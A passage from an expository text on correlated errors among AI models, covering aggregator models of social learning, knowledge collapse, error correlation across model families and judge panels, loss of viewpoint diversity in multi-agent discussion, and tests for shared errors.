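where a high ρ means that it updates slowly. Each person gives a share β of their attention to the aggregator and divides the rest among their contacts as before.

In the earlier star of 101 reviewers, the hub started at 40 and the leaves at 70 on average. The plain average was 69.7, but the hub pulled the consensus down to 55. If we add an aggregator that weights everybody equally and receives 10 per cent of everyone's attention, it averages the starting scores in the first round and reports 69.7. Meanwhile the reviewers, who can't see its report yet, move to 55 on average. From then on, the reviewers' scores and the aggregator's move towards each other.

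If the aggregator replaces 90 per cent of its figure in each round, it soon adopts the reviewers' distorted view, and they all settle at 56.5. If it replaces only 1 per cent, they settle at 68.4, close to the plain average. The slow aggregator preserves what people thought before they influenced one another, much as a developer's original documents do.

A slow aggregator can also preserve a bad start. If it learned only from the hub, its first report would be 40, and the group would settle at about 41.

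The main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that designers don't know exactly who listens to whom or how much people rely on the aggregator. If the aggregator updates slowly enough, a range of training weights improves the consensus across all the plausible networks, but above a certain speed no such range exists. Training mostly on a majority group does more harm as the groups become more segregated, because members of the majority already reinforce one another. Extra weight on the minority can correct this when segregation is moderate but may overcorrect when it is high.

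Local aggregators, each trained on people who know about one topic, improve learning even if they update quickly, because a mistake about one topic doesn't spread to the others. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes the group less accurate on at least one topic. In averaging theory's terms, a global aggregator is a prominent group with one member.

These results assume that people average mechanically and receive no new evidence after the start. A second model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), allows new evidence to arrive. In this model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to general knowledge, through what Acemoglu and colleagues call a "thin" public signal.

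Accurate personal advice from AI reduces the reason to make that effort. If people cut back sharply enough in response, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually vanish, so that more accurate advice leaves society worse off. This resembles the cascade in which agents must pay for their signals and only the first agent buys one. Whether people cut back this much is an empirical question that can't be settled with the model alone.

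### Mixing models

Using models from different developers reduces shared error less than one might expect. On a broad set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's value fell from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, partly because it had fewer members and partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

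Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a lower correlation may bring little benefit. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

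If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same one at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors correlate at r = 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. With a partner from another family, at r = 0.26, the figure is 8.2 per cent. But if that partner accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the figure rises to 9.5 per cent. An operator who picks a weaker model for diversity may therefore gain almost nothing.

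Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Comparing the majority with the best model slightly understates the benefit of voting, because someone without the answer key may not know which model is best. The nine judges' majority was right 72 per cent of the time, which was hardly better than the best judge but clearly better than the judges' average of 67.5 per cent.

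Chen found that when models are equally good, a diverse group does better than repeated answers from one model. There is less evidence for choosing models by an estimate of how differently they produce their answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found somewhat fewer shared wrong answers in groups chosen this way, but the difference was within the margins of error.

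### Slowing the loss of independence

Agents that begin with different views may lose them in discussion. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) assigned 25 agents positions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction, balanced between the two sides. The agents discussed the topic for ten rounds on one of three networks. In a control condition, the same agents wrote the same number of replies but saw only their own earlier text.

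Groups ended with less varied positions than their controls in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position was on the same side. But the control agents, which worked alone, also lost 44 per cent of their variance, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds, as they drifted towards positions that the model tended to produce anyway. Slightly more than half of the groups' total loss therefore happened without discussion, and hiding messages could not have prevented it.

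Fadel and colleagues then tested three changes to the prompts and procedure. In the first, agents wrote a private reply as well as a public one, and were prompted to rely on their own view. In the second, they saw arguments without names or duplicates, and changed position only if they would have done so whichever side's arguments came first. This version also brought back arguments for a side that had nearly disappeared. In the third, agents had to begin with an observation from their assigned role, such as nurse or shop owner.

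Without any of these changes, the variance had halved by about the third round. Each change delayed the halving by roughly one round. The second change preserved the most variance, but even it left groups less varied than agents working alone. Such a delay may be enough for a panel that votes after one exchange, though not for agents that work together for days. Each group ran on copies of a single model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how long a team of different models would stay diverse.

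### Finding shared errors and adding independent evidence

An operator who can't make models independent can still look for their shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error that the operator can detect without an answer key. For the models' text answers, the test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors. It can't detect the others, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

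Lowering the correlation between the judges' errors helps more than enlarging the panel. Doubling the nine judges to 18 at the same correlation would raise their value from 2.2 independent votes to 2.4, whereas halving the correlation would raise it to 3.5. Adding to the original nine one person who is as accurate as one of the models, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the value to 3.2 if that person's judgment counted for 31 per cent of the result, but only to 2.6 if all ten votes counted equally.

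That gain depends on the person not consulting the models first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI forecasters correlated at 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. A community of human forecasters was considerably more accurate than any of the three. The paper warns that human forecasters may become less independent as they come to rely on AI tools.
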